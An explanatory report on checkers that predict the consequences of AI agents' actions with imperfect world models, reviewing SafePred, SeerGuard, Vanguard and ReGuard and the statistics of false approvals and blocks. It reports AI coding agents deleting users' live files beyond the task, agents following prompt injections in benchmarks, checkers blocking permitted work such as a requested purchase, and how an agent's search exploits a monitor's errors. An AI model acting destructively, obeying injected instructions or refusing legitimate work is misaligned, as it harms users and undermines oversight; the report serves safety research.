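# Checking an AI agent's actions with an imperfect world model

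## What does it mean to check an action against a world model, and how can the model be wrong?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands on a computer or moving a robot. Some actions do irreversible damage, so developers often add a second system, a checker, that can approve a proposed action, block it or replace it with another before the agent acts. Many checkers only compare the proposed action with a list of forbidden commands. Others predict what the action would do and judge the predicted result. These checkers need a world model, which is anything that predicts what follows from an action in a given state, such as written equations, a simulator or a trained network.

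Every world model differs from the world somewhere. It leaves things out, its numbers are slightly off, and its information about the present may be out of date. The difference between what the model predicts and what happens is called model mismatch. Much of it is harmless, but it is dangerous when it changes the checker's verdict, so that the checker approves a harmful action or blocks a harmless one. How far people can rely on the checker depends on how often this happens and whether they can put an upper limit on that rate in advance.

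### One check from start to finish

In a simple example, an agent drives a cart along a straight track and tries to get close to the wall at the end, but the cart must never touch it. When the agent proposes another push forward, the checker starts with an estimate of the cart's current state, meaning its position and speed. The world model uses that estimate and the proposed push to predict the cart's state one or more steps ahead; the number of steps is the horizon. The safety specification defines which outcomes count as harmful, in this case contact with the wall. The checker can score each prediction by the distance left between the cart and the wall. If the score meets a set threshold, the push goes ahead; otherwise, the cart switches to a fallback, a simple, trusted action, which here is full braking.

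Agents that operate a computer can follow the same steps. In *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), an action a passes if r(a) ≤ τ, where r(a) is its predicted risk and τ is a fixed threshold. If no candidate action passes, the agent has to propose again.

A cart can be well short of the wall after a push and still be rolling too fast to stop, so a better score than its position is the stopping margin, the room left if braking started now. The base filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) monitors this margin and blends a braking command into the proposed one when the margin gets too small. Control engineers call this kind of checker a safety filter. It passes an action only if a safe fallback remains available afterwards. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that tests the proposed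 action, a fallback policy, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposal when the test fails. If the cart starts in a state from which braking works, and the filter rejects every push after which braking would no longer work, the cart stays safe for as long as it runs, because every check starts from a state in which braking still works.

That argument relies on the model to predict both the push and the braking. If the track is slicker than the model assumes, the cart coasts further after the push and also takes longer to stop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns more generally that one shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission and the fallback.

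Software is easier to keep safe in one respect, because files stay as they were if the checker refuses to run a command, whereas a rolling cart keeps rolling when its controller does nothing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical treatment of checkers for tool-using agents, defines a block as an action with no external effect, which makes it a safe default. Ray acknowledges that this simplification ignores delays, retries, and the way a block can change what the agent proposes next.

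### False approvals and false blocks

A false approval is a harmful action that the checker lets through, and a false block is a harmless action that it stops. Whether an action counts as harmful depends on what it would really do, whatever the model predicted. False blocks are therefore harder to notice, because nobody sees what the blocked action would have done, while a false approval often causes visible damage.

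Ray expresses both as rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful proposals that pass, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless proposals that the checker flags. Because the two rates have different bases, a lower rate can still mean more errors. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 proposals are harmful. A checker with a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent then lets one harmful action through and flags about 100 harmless ones.

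A checker that blocks every action never misses a violation, but it is useless. Ray therefore requires a checker to be both sound, meaning that the executed actions never violate the safety policy, and transparent, meaning that the checker never alters a sequence of actions that complies with the policy. With a fallible judge, moving the threshold improves one and worsens the other. Ray also uses a classical result from statistics to show that, for any miss rate the operator will tolerate, the information available to the checker sets a lowest possible false-block rate. No rule or combination of rules can achieve a lower rate at the same miss rate without more information. This result assumes that the checker's verdicts do not change the information it receives.

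Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space. The agent finds a large folder that looks like old temporary files and proposes to delete it. The checker has the folder's name, size and date, and its world model predicts that the deletion will remove the folder, free space and change nothing else. The checker approves. But the folder contains a link, an entry that points to files stored elsewhere, and the deletion tool follows links, so it also deletes the live data stored there. A truly disposable folder with the same name, size and date would get the same score, so a threshold strict enough to stop this deletion would stop the harmless one as well.

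Something very close to this seems to have happened in September 2026. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays a developer's account, from a since-deleted Reddit post, of how the coding agent Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was cleaning up a test environment with 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files, and it followed them. Of the roughly 55,550 files it deleted, only about 7,300 belonged to the cleanup. The story rests on one developer's word, but the mechanism is not unusual. A checker whose world model treated those pointers as ordinary folders would have approved the cleanup.

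### Where the error gets in

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, divides a decision into six stages: incoming data, the estimate of the state, the prediction, its evaluation, the executed action, and the feedback that updates the system. It assigns a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong and treats everything after that as propagation. Feedback mostly affects later checks. For a single check, it helps to divide the earlier stages a little further.

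The prediction can start from the wrong state. If a position reading arrives late, the cart is already nearer the wall than the checker estimates. Wang and colleagues distinguish a reading that is old on arrival from a stale memory, where good readings come in but the stored picture no longer matches the present. Software agents can also act from a wrong state. In July 2026 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Most commonly, the model had full access and no sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can touch), and it tried to redefine $HOME, the variable that holds the home folder's location, to use it for a temporary directory. Deleting a temporary directory would have been harmless, but the model deleted the real home folder by mistake.

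Even with the right state, a model can still have the wrong rule for how the state changes. The cart's main error is of this kind, because the checker has the correct position and speed but its formula for the effect of a push or a brake is slightly off. The fault can be harder to spot in models that learn from data. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns that poor visibility goes together with collisions. That association alone doesn't show how safety changes when visibility deteriorates. Every check concerns the effect of an intervention, the agent's action, and a record of what usually goes together may not contain that information.

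In the deletion example, the model leaves out a variable, so the checker cannot record that a folder contains a link. This resembles the wrong estimate of the state in the $HOME case, but there the system could have represented the correct state. Wang and colleagues use the term "state aliasing" for situations that differ in reality but are identical in the model. They also point out that information irrelevant to the task may be essential to safety. That applies here, since where a link points hardly matters to someone who only wants disk space.

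Hidden effects of this kind are common in software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably predict what a command will do to files before it runs. In the paper's illustration, an agent runs "make", a standard command for building a program, and a script several calls down leaks the user's private key and then corrupts it. The public reports can't establish how often such problems occur, but they do show that a command's text is a poor guide to its effects.

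A model can also leave out chance. Many models return a single future, usually the most likely one. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car turning left across traffic. The most likely future is a clear crossing, but the less likely possibility that a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction may still determine whether accelerating is defensible. The cart has a milder form of the problem, because its grip on the track varies from moment to moment. If the variation is symmetric, even a formula that is right on average gives a stopping point that the real cart overshoots about half the time.

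The judgement of harm can also be wrong, even when the prediction is perfect. Chen and colleagues stress that predicting a state is not the same as predicting its risk. In their example, an agent deletes log files as predicted, but when an audit takes place months later, nobody can trace what happened. A specification that covers only the loss of user documents would not flag this deletion. The form of the limit also matters because, as Wang and colleagues note, a cap on average harm over many runs can permit a few disastrous ones that a cap on each run would forbid.

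What counts as harm may also depend on parts of the environment that aren't mentioned in the user's instruction. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) kept users' instructions unchanged in 45 computer tasks but altered the environment so that each task contained a hazard and a safe way to avoid it. An agent finished 17 tasks (37.8 percent) unsafely without a checker and 15 (33.3 percent) with the strongest checker tested, which is a small improvement in a small sample.

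Finally, the world can change between the prediction and the action. *Physical AI* lists slipping objects, people walking in and failing sensors as things that no check of a plan can anticipate. On a computer, another program may write live files into the folder just after the checker has looked at it. The cart's brake command may arrive late. Wang and colleagues count a late or altered command as an execution error. If the command is carried out as intended but the response is unexpected, they count it as an error in the model's rule of change. Both errors can leave the same dent in the wall, so telling them apart takes a log of both states and commands.

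Most of these errors usually don't affect the decision. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it alters a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are feasible or which one is safest. For a checker that compares one action with a threshold, an error is decision-critical if it flips the verdict. Mispredicting the cart's position by a hand's breadth doesn't matter in the middle of the track but can cause a crash near the end.

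### What more data can and cannot fix

More data can reduce only some of a model's errors. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) sets out the standard distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be reduced with more information, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and cannot. The cart's braking involves both. If nobody knows the average strength of its brakes, a series of test stops will give a good estimate. Braking will still vary from one stop to the next, and more tests will measure that variation more accurately without reducing it.

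Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on the model, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman emphasise. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise notes that a model that tracks more hidden variables can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. If the cart had a sensor for damp patches on the track, part of its random variation would become predictable.

The deletion example involves no randomness. The folder either contains a link or it does not, so the checker is uncertain only because it lacks information. Whether more data would reduce that uncertainty depends on where the data come from, although on the usual definition they should. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case with a hidden two-valued fact that does not affect the training data. However many samples the learner collects, its uncertainty about the fact stays at log 2, that of a fair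 coin toss, yet one observation from outside the training conditions reveals the answer. The paper therefore distinguishes ignorance that more samples of the same kind reduce from ignorance that only a different source of data can remove.

The hidden link belongs to the latter part. Training a checker on a million deletions of ordinary folders could leave it more confident about this folder and just as wrong, while a single query about where the folder's entries point would reveal the link. Adjusting the model's probabilities would not help, because none of its predicted futures contains a link. As Ma and colleagues observe, better calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the possibilities the model represents.

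## How do existing checkers predict what an AI agent's action will do?

Most checkers for AI agents are reactive, meaning they judge a request or a proposed action only by how it looks at that moment. Four designs published since 2025 show the main ways to predict an action's consequences instead. Their developers have tested them on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) and in simulators, but none of the papers reports using them to guard agents doing real work.

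Chen and colleagues give an example of what a reactive checker misses. An agent setting up a Python project finds that the computer has the wrong version of Python, so it proposes changing the version for the whole machine. That gets the project running, and a check of the action alone would probably pass it. But other programs on the machine depend on the old version, so the change can break them, and repairing the damage can require reinstalling the operating system.

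### Forecasts in words

In three of the designs, the world model is a large language model that writes its forecasts in ordinary sentences. SafePred, built by Chen and colleagues, covers desktop programs and websites. For each proposed action, its model receives the user's task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps, a list of safety policies and a text description of the current screen. It then writes a short-term forecast of the next screen, such as which window will open, and a long-term forecast of whether the action will advance the task, create an obstacle that is hard to undo, or lead away from what the user wanted.

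SafePred makes its long-term forecast without simulating the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulation unreliable on interfaces that change or contain attacks. The forecast is therefore closer to an informed guess. The same model lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and a fixed rule turns this list into the risk score that SafePred compares with its threshold. After a rejection, the agent receives an explanation of the predicted harm, revises its plan and proposes another action. In one test, SafePred rejected an agent's attempt to type a made-up password into an administrator's prompt, and the agent then waited for the user to enter the real one. The algorithm limits the number of attempts but does not specify what happens when they run out.

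*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checks phone agents in two stages. The first screens the user's instruction and refuses openly harmful ones, such as a request to forward all verification codes to a phone number. The second runs before every tap or text entry. A model receives a screenshot and the proposed action, describes the next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe with a short reason. An unsafe label at either stage ends the task. The forecast covers only the next screen, so the label has to account for any later harm.

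Real records of harmful phone use are scarce, so Yu and colleagues added invented ones to the training data. In one of their examples, the user asks for a white T-shirt from Amazon, the agent taps the checkout button, and the payment page appears. The label is "unsafe", on the grounds that the payment is unauthorised. The forecast is reasonable, but the label is questionable because the user asked for the shirt. Labels like this can teach a checker to block work that people want done.

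A checker can recognise some harms only by considering what the agent did much earlier. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a 3D-lighting tool, which works with the installed graphics driver, and later plans to install a newer driver for a different job. The update looks routine but would break the lighting tool. The paper's checker, Vanguard, reads the user's instruction and the record of the task so far, then writes a short summary of both what the agent will probably do next and what will result.

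Vanguard then uses its own summary and the record to return one of three labels: safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Its instructions for this step are to treat the summary only as a hint, since it may be wrong. Only the "unsafe" label blocks the action, so actions labelled "potentially unsafe" go through. Unlike SafePred, Vanguard has no step that helps the agent find a safer alternative.

Janus, the method that trains Vanguard, rewards a forecast S with

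r = (1 − λ) · Sim(S, s) + λ · u,

where Sim measures how closely S agrees with a summary s of what happened next, u is the average score of the verdicts that the model reaches after reading S, and λ is set to 0.5. Half the reward is thus for being right about the future and half for being useful to the judge. Both halves seem necessary. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded only agreement with the future, the agent completed 35 percent of harmless tasks on one benchmark, compared with 68 percent under the mixed reward.

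Vanguard's 75,180 training examples come from simulated tasks in which one language model acted as the agent and another generated the tools' replies. If those replies differ from what real tools would return, Vanguard can learn to predict the wrong consequences.

### Predicting a margin instead of a description

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) takes its approach from control engineering. Its guardrail, ReGuard, is a safety filter that works on text. Refusing to act does not stop a moving car, so ReGuard pairs its monitor with a fallback recovery policy, which is a learned rule for choosing safe actions.

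ReGuard does not describe the future at all. It predicts one number, the closest that the system will come to failure if it does its best to stay safe from now on:

V(z) = max over policies π of [ min over times t of ℓ(sₜ) ].

Here z is the agent's text-based picture of the situation, sₜ is the true state at time t, and ℓ is the distance to failure, such as the gap to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. A negative value means no policy can avoid failure. The cart's stopping margin in the earlier example is a simple case, with full braking as the only policy. The monitor scores a proposed action by the smaller of the margin just after the action and the best margin it predicts is achievable from there. If the score is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest score.

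Pandya and colleagues train the monitor and the recovery policy together through reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error. The training signal comes from outcomes in a simulator, such as collisions, so no human or language model has to label actions as safe. The method needs a simulator with reliable outcomes, which many software tasks lack, and it works for one fixed safety specification at a time. Other groups have built such filters for robots using camera images.

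### How much harm they stopped, and at what cost

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent running GPT-4o, using two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks in which the agent may misbehave on its own or meet a prompt injection, an instruction an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads. The agent complied with the safety policies in 87 percent of tasks without a checker and 99 percent with SafePred, and its task completion rose from 22 to 35 percent. With HarmonyGuard, a reactive checker that also gives the agent feedback, compliance was 93 percent and task completion was 24 percent. On WASP, which contains prompt injections on websites, compliance was 54.8 percent without a checker, 92.9 percent with HarmonyGuard and 97.6 percent with SafePred.

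It is unclear how much of this gain comes from prediction. Chen and colleagues had several checkers label individual steps in recorded WASP tasks. SafePred labeled 90.6 percent correctly, HarmonyGuard 89.5 percent, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another reactive model, 89.4 percent. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also flagged fewer safe steps than SafePred (2.5 percent against 4.5 percent). Because the checkers are this close on single steps, much of SafePred's larger lead on whole tasks may come from the advice it gives after a rejection.

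The evidence on delayed harm, SafePred's main claimed advantage, is also thin. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks and report that the agent complied on 93.2 percent of them without a checker and 100 percent with SafePred, a difference of three tasks. The 35.0 percent completion rate they give for these tasks is probably a copying error, because it is the same as the rate for the whole benchmark and doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 44.

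At a false-block rate of 4.5 percent per step, an agent taking 20 harmless steps would have a 60 percent chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent. After a false block, SafePred makes the agent try again, whereas SeerGuard ends the task. SafePred's checks add time and text even when they approve every action. On OS-Harm, the average task took about three times as long with SafePred as without a checker and used nearly twice as much text.

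Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard on 150 risky and 100 harmless phone tasks and combined the results into two scores. The safety-utility score, where higher is better, is ω times the share of risky tasks that the agent refuses plus (1 − ω) times the share of harmless tasks that it completes. The risk-cost score, where lower is better, is α times the share of risky tasks that the agent completes plus (1 − α) times the share of harmless tasks that it refuses. With both weights at 0.8, SeerGuard raised the safety-utility score of an agent running the small model Qwen3-VL from 0.191 to 0.596 and lowered its risk-cost score from 0.347 to 0.130.

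These scores are hard to interpret on their own, but Yu and colleagues report each one at four weights, which is enough to calculate the underlying rates. The table shows these rates in percent, without and with SeerGuard. The rates for a group of tasks may not add up to 100, because an agent can also fail without refusing.

| Agent | Risky tasks completed | Risky tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks refused |
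|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 43 → 12 | 13 → 66 | 42 → 34 | 0 → 17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37 → 13 | 49 → 69 | 92 → 65 | 1 → 22 |
| Gemini-3.1 | 46 → 16 | 49 → 79 | 93 → 69 | 0 → 26 |

SeerGuard prevented roughly two thirds of the harmful completions, but it also made the two stronger agents complete about a quarter less harmless work. This loss is largely obscured in the paper's scores because they give safety a weight of 0.8. A checker that refused every task would get a safety-utility score of 0.8, higher than any system in the paper. Its risk-cost score would be 0.2, worse than SeerGuard's but better than any of the three unguarded agents'.

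The action check provided most of the protection. The Qwen3-VL agent's risk-cost score was 0.310 with only the instruction screen and 0.141 with only the action check. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that 136 of the 150 risky tasks had harmless-looking instructions. The checks shortened the average task from 3.49 minutes to 3.35, because refused tasks end early.

Vanguard has the best reported results. Xiong and colleagues ran it with a Qwen3-32B agent on four benchmarks and measured how often an attack or other built-in hazard led to harm. The average was 39.7 percent with no guard, 23.0 percent across six other defences and 7.1 percent with Vanguard. The largest drop was on LPS-Bench, whose tasks involve delayed consequences. Vanguard reduced the rate there from 84.2 to 7.5 percent, while the next-best defence reduced it to 32.3 percent.

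There is much less evidence about harmless tasks, because only one of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo, supplied a completion rate for them. The agent completed 68 percent of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks both with and without Vanguard. There is no such figure for LPS-Bench, where Vanguard made the biggest difference and where overblocking would be easiest to miss. A variant of Vanguard with λ set to 0.75 cut average attack success on three benchmarks from 7.2 to 3.4 percent, but completion of harmless AgentDojo tasks fell to 46 percent.

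Xiong and colleagues also limited how much of each task's record Vanguard could read. When it had only the first quarter, attacks succeeded 28.0 percent of the time on average across the same three benchmarks, and almost half succeeded on LPS-Bench. The average fell to 17.5 percent with half the record, 12.1 percent with three quarters and 7.2 percent with all of it. Vanguard's predictions evidently depend in large part on information that appears late in the record.

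For ReGuard, Pandya and colleagues built a simulated driving task in which a language model reads a description of the road and chooses whether to steer left, right or straight on. When the recovery policy did all the driving, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. A controller with access to the exact state succeeded in 85.2 percent of runs, and the best general-purpose language model without special training succeeded in 39.5 percent. ReGuard also raised the success rates of three other driving agents when it stepped in only at moments of predicted danger. A classifier trained to spot immediate collisions had a lower failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever the classifier raised an alarm, and no more cars reached the goal than with no guard.

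The shopping test was much smaller, with only eight starting carts. The agent had to get each cart's total under 50 dollars by removing up to five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, and the model it was built from succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without any safety training, so this experiment provides little evidence about the method.

### Were the predictions themselves right?

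A checker can reach the right verdict from a wrong forecast, for example by blocking a dangerous deletion because it expects the wrong file to disappear. SafePred's evaluation cannot detect this because Chen and colleagues scored only verdicts and task outcomes, not whether the predicted screens matched the real ones.

Yu and colleagues tested the forecasts with yes-or-no questions about what the next phone screen would contain. SeerGuard's model answered 76.2 percent correctly, compared with 70.2 percent for the same model before training and 83.2 percent for people. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, and the trained model still got almost a quarter of the questions wrong. Better prediction also did not guarantee better judgement of risk. MobileWorld, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model to predict screens but not to assess risk, did slightly better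 than the untrained model on these questions but was worse at telling harmful task records from harmless ones.

SeerGuard's own model did not reliably tell harmful records from harmless ones. Given 102 of each, it flagged 79 percent of the harmful ones, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 40 percent of the harmless ones.

Xiong and colleagues do not report how often Vanguard's forecasts were correct, but they did measure how much the errors affected attack success. They replaced each forecast with a summary of what really happened next, which no working checker could have. Average attack success fell only from 7.2 to 5.2 percent. Most of the failures therefore remained even with perfect foresight, which suggests that they came from the judging step or another part of the system. The forecasts were still useful. When the researchers removed them at run time, attack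 success rose to 12.3 percent and completion of harmless tasks fell from 68 to 56 percent, although part of that drop may have occurred because Vanguard had learned to work with forecasts.

ReGuard uses the same number as its prediction and its verdict, so Pandya and colleagues could check both against what happened in the driving simulator. The monitor approved 99 percent of the actions after which its recovery policy kept the car safe. It rejected only 56 percent of the actions after which the recovery policy failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the recovery policy's ability to recover. This is a serious fault in a safety filter, because every approval depends on that ability.

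### Models that imitate a terminal or a website

Other developers train language models to imitate the computer. The model receives the state of a terminal or web page, the history of the session and the agent's next action, and it writes out what it predicts the computer would return. A checker could in principle use such a model to predict an action's effects before the agent takes it, although developers built the two models here for other purposes.

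The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) predicts the responses of seven environments, including terminals, websites, phones and search engines, and draws on more than ten million recorded sessions. The team uses it mainly to train agents in simulation, which avoids having to set up real environments. To measure accuracy, the team collected 2,170 real responses and had GPT-5.2 rate the model's predictions against them on format, factual correctness, consistency, realism and completeness. The larger version of the model averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 68.5 on software engineering, 57.7 on terminals, 51.0 on websites and 37.8 on search. These scores are quality ratings, not the percentage of predictions that were correct. Predictions rated lowest on factual correctness.

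The rating rules are reasonable for a practice environment but lenient for a checker. The output of a calculation has to match exactly, but content that was on the machine before the session began, such as existing files, only has to be plausible, because a simulator cannot determine it. The hidden link in the earlier deletion example was such content, so a prediction that showed a folder of ordinary temporary files could have earned a good rating and still led to the loss of the live data. The Qwen Team likewise found that training in simulation works less well when the model lacks a detailed description of the starting state.

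Accuracy can be much higher when the program text determines the answer. Meta trained its Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), on line-by-line records of how variables change as more than 120 million Python functions run. The model scores 94.3 percent on the output part of CruxEval, which tests predictions of what short Python functions return. Meta released it for noncommercial research, mainly on writing code. The function records leave out global variables and external side effects, such as deleting a file.

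Code World Model was also trained on three million sessions in which agents edited files and ran commands, and these training data do include the computer's replies, but only as printed text. On Linux, a successful delete command normally prints nothing, so a model can predict the terminal's output perfectly without representing which files are gone.

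## Why can a model that is accurate on average still approve harmful actions?

An average weights all predictions equally, but only a few of them can change a checker's verdict. In the cart example, the checker approves a push if the predicted stopping margin is above zero. If the cart would actually overrun by 10 centimetres, a prediction that is 11 centimetres too optimistic leads the checker to approve the push wrongly.

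Suppose engineers test the model on 10,000 recorded pushes. In 9,950 of them, the cart is far from the wall and the model is off by 1 centimetre. In the other 50, the cart is close to the wall and brakes hard, and the model is off by 30 centimetres. The average error is low, just over 1 centimetre, but the model is inaccurate in the cases where it is hardest for the checker to tell a safe push from a harmful one.

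### Where the data run out

Real records are often this lopsided, because careful operators avoid dangerous situations. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a further distortion in driving data. The people who record the data usually resolve a conflict before it becomes a crash, so even the dangerous moments in the recordings almost always end safely. A model trained on these recordings learns to predict that dangerous situations will end safely. *ReSim* (2025) reported that models trained only on expert driving predict futures that are consistently safe and inaccurate.

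The 2026 paper measured this optimism using 100 dashcam recordings that end in a crash involving the filming car. In one test, Vista and GEM, two existing models that generate video of the road ahead, each received a single image from about half a second before impact and the path the car really took. Vista showed a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes, and GEM in 12. In many of the others, the generated video showed the filming car leaving its prescribed path, for example by stopping, or the other vehicle keeping pace so that the gap never closed. In one scene, Vista made a crossing van vanish. The predictions started so close to impact that errors building up over a long prediction can't be the main explanation.

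The researchers trained their own model on a roughly even mix of routine driving data and a collection of accident videos. It showed the collision in 86 scenes. But it also showed a crash in four of 50 crash-free clips from the accident collection, while Vista and GEM each did so in one.

The difference also affected the choice of actions. In six staged trials, a dummy pedestrian crossed in front of a van with a human driver. The researchers then used each model to choose between braking and driving on at ten moments per trial. Once the dummy had started to cross, Vista's predictions led to braking in 30 percent of decisions, while the new model's predictions led to braking in all of them. Before the crossing, the new model led to unnecessary braking in 3 of 30 decisions, while Vista never did.

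### When harm is rare

Even a checker with fairly low error rates can be wrong about most of the actions it blocks, because harmful actions are usually a small minority of what an agent proposes. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and the checker misses 10 percent of the harmful ones and blocks 2 percent of the harmless ones. It then blocks 90 harmful actions and 1,998 harmless ones.

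| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Blocked | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 blocked actions, about 4 percent, are harmful. Someone who reviews them all would see about 22 harmless actions for every harmful one, and might well start approving them without checking.

In general, if a share p of the actions is harmful and the checker has a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, the share of blocks that are correct is

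p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

When p is 0.001, catching more harmful actions barely improves the share of blocks that are correct. Halving the miss rate raises it from 4.3 to 4.5 percent. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.09 percent.

The checker is still useful because it reduces the number of harmful actions from 100 to 10, and an approved action is harmful about once in 9,800 times instead of once in 1,000. Overall accuracy is misleading here because this checker gets 98.0 percent of its verdicts right, while a checker that approved everything would get 99.9 percent right without preventing any harmful actions.

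Benchmarks can hide the problem because their designers deliberately include many harmful cases. On a test where half the actions are harmful, 98 percent of the same checker's blocks would be correct. SeerGuard's model, discussed in the previous section, flagged 79 percent of harmful phone records and about 40 percent of harmless ones. On that balanced test, about two thirds of its flags were correct. If one record in a thousand were harmful, about one flag in 500 would be correct.

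The same arithmetic applies to the driving model. Suppose a crash were imminent in one of every 1,000 moments checked, which is surely far too many for ordinary traffic. With a detection rate of 86 percent and a false-collision rate of 8 percent, the model would raise about 93 false alarms for each correct one. On 100 clips of routine city driving, none of the three models exceeded a false-collision rate of 1 percent. Even a 1 percent rate would still produce about 12 false alarms for each correct one.

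### How a search finds the model's mistakes

These calculations assume that the agent's choice of action is independent of the checker's errors. This assumption fails when the agent compares many options by their predicted outcomes, because it tends to pick one that the model overestimates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, gives several definitions, and the relevant one here is the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true mean.

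Suppose the agent considers 100 plans for the cart, each of which would overrun the safe limit by 10 centimetres. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. A plan picked at random passes only if the model underestimates how far the cart will travel by more than two standard deviations, which happens 2.3 percent of the time. But across all 100 plans, the largest underestimate averages about 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 centimetres, so the best-looking plan appears, on average, to stop 2.5 centimetres short of the limit. The chance that it passes is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent.

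The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates searched, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 to 3.2 for 1,000. Similarly, an agent that proposes a new plan after each rejection would get one of these harmful plans approved within ten tries about 21 percent of the time.

In practice, similar plans tend to have similar errors, which weakens the effect. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.5, the best-looking of 100 plans scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the average candidate. An error shared by all the plans doesn't affect which one the search picks, but it can still make every plan look safe.

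The risk also depends on how the agent chooses its plan. If it chooses for reasons unrelated to the checker's errors, the model is no more likely to overrate that plan than any other. The risk is greatest when the agent plans with the same world model that the checker uses. Someone who deliberately searched for the model's mistakes could make its approvals even less reliable.

### Why a second model may not help

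Training a separate model for the checker doesn't solve the problem if both models make the same mistakes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example. An action is a number t between 0 and 1. Its true value rises in a straight line to a peak of 1 at t = 1 − ε, for a small ε, and then drops to zero at t = 1. For the cart, t could be how far it rolls towards the wall, where closer is better until the last stretch.

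An analyst has unlimited data without noise, spread evenly over all values of t, but fits a single straight line that starts at zero. The mean squared error of this line is

ε(4 − ε) / 12.

If ε is 0.01, that is about 0.0033, which corresponds to a typical error of 6 percent of the peak. Because the line keeps rising, the model rates t = 1 as the best action and predicts a value of 0.995, but the true value is zero. A smaller ε reduces the average error, but the true value of the best-rated action is still zero.

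Splitting the data between two models doesn't help, because both would learn the same line. Bastani and colleagues show that, when the models are trained on separate data, the expected overstatement equals the second model's average error on the actions that the first model leads people to choose. That error can be large even when the second model's average error over all recorded actions is tiny.

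The problem also appears in more realistic settings. Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities, with no assignment method able to beat chance. Standard model-based evaluations still showed employment gains of around 60 percent. Published studies of the real problem had used similar methods to estimate gains of 22 to 75 percent. Those gains may still be real, and one of the research groups has since established gains without relying on a model's predictions.

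Model-free estimates of this kind use recorded outcomes from cases where the past choice matched the new method's choice. They work best when the past choices were random. A checker can rarely use them, because people don't run randomised trials of harmful actions.

### Low prediction error and poor choices

Learned models of physical tasks show a related gap between predicting outcomes and choosing actions. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) studies models that compress each camera image into a list of numbers and predict the next list. It uses four simulated environments, including one with two rooms joined by a doorway and another with a robot gripper that moves a cube.

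For 10,000 recorded steps in each environment, the researchers kept the start and the recorded result fixed and changed the action slightly in the direction that should lower the model's prediction error. In several settings, a substantial share of the changed actions had a lower error than the action that had produced the result. The researchers then executed 1,000 of these lower-error actions for each model, environment and size of change. On average, the actions missed the recorded result, and larger changes missed by more.

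Some of this follows from the design, since repeating the original action in the simulator should reproduce the recorded result and no alternative can get closer. The important finding is that a planner with this result as its goal would rate a worse action above the one that achieves it.

Wang, Gao and colleagues also added a training penalty for cases where altered actions get a lower average error than the real ones. They tested it on two existing models. With the penalty, planning success for one of them, SMWM, rose from 82.0 to 95.8 percent on a strict version of the two-room task and from 66.2 to 72.4 percent on a strict cube task. Its success on the other four tests rose by between 1.0 and 5.4 percentage points. Results varied by a few points between runs of the planner, and the researchers did not report how much they would vary if the models were retrained. The tests measured whether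 the agent reached its goal, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety.

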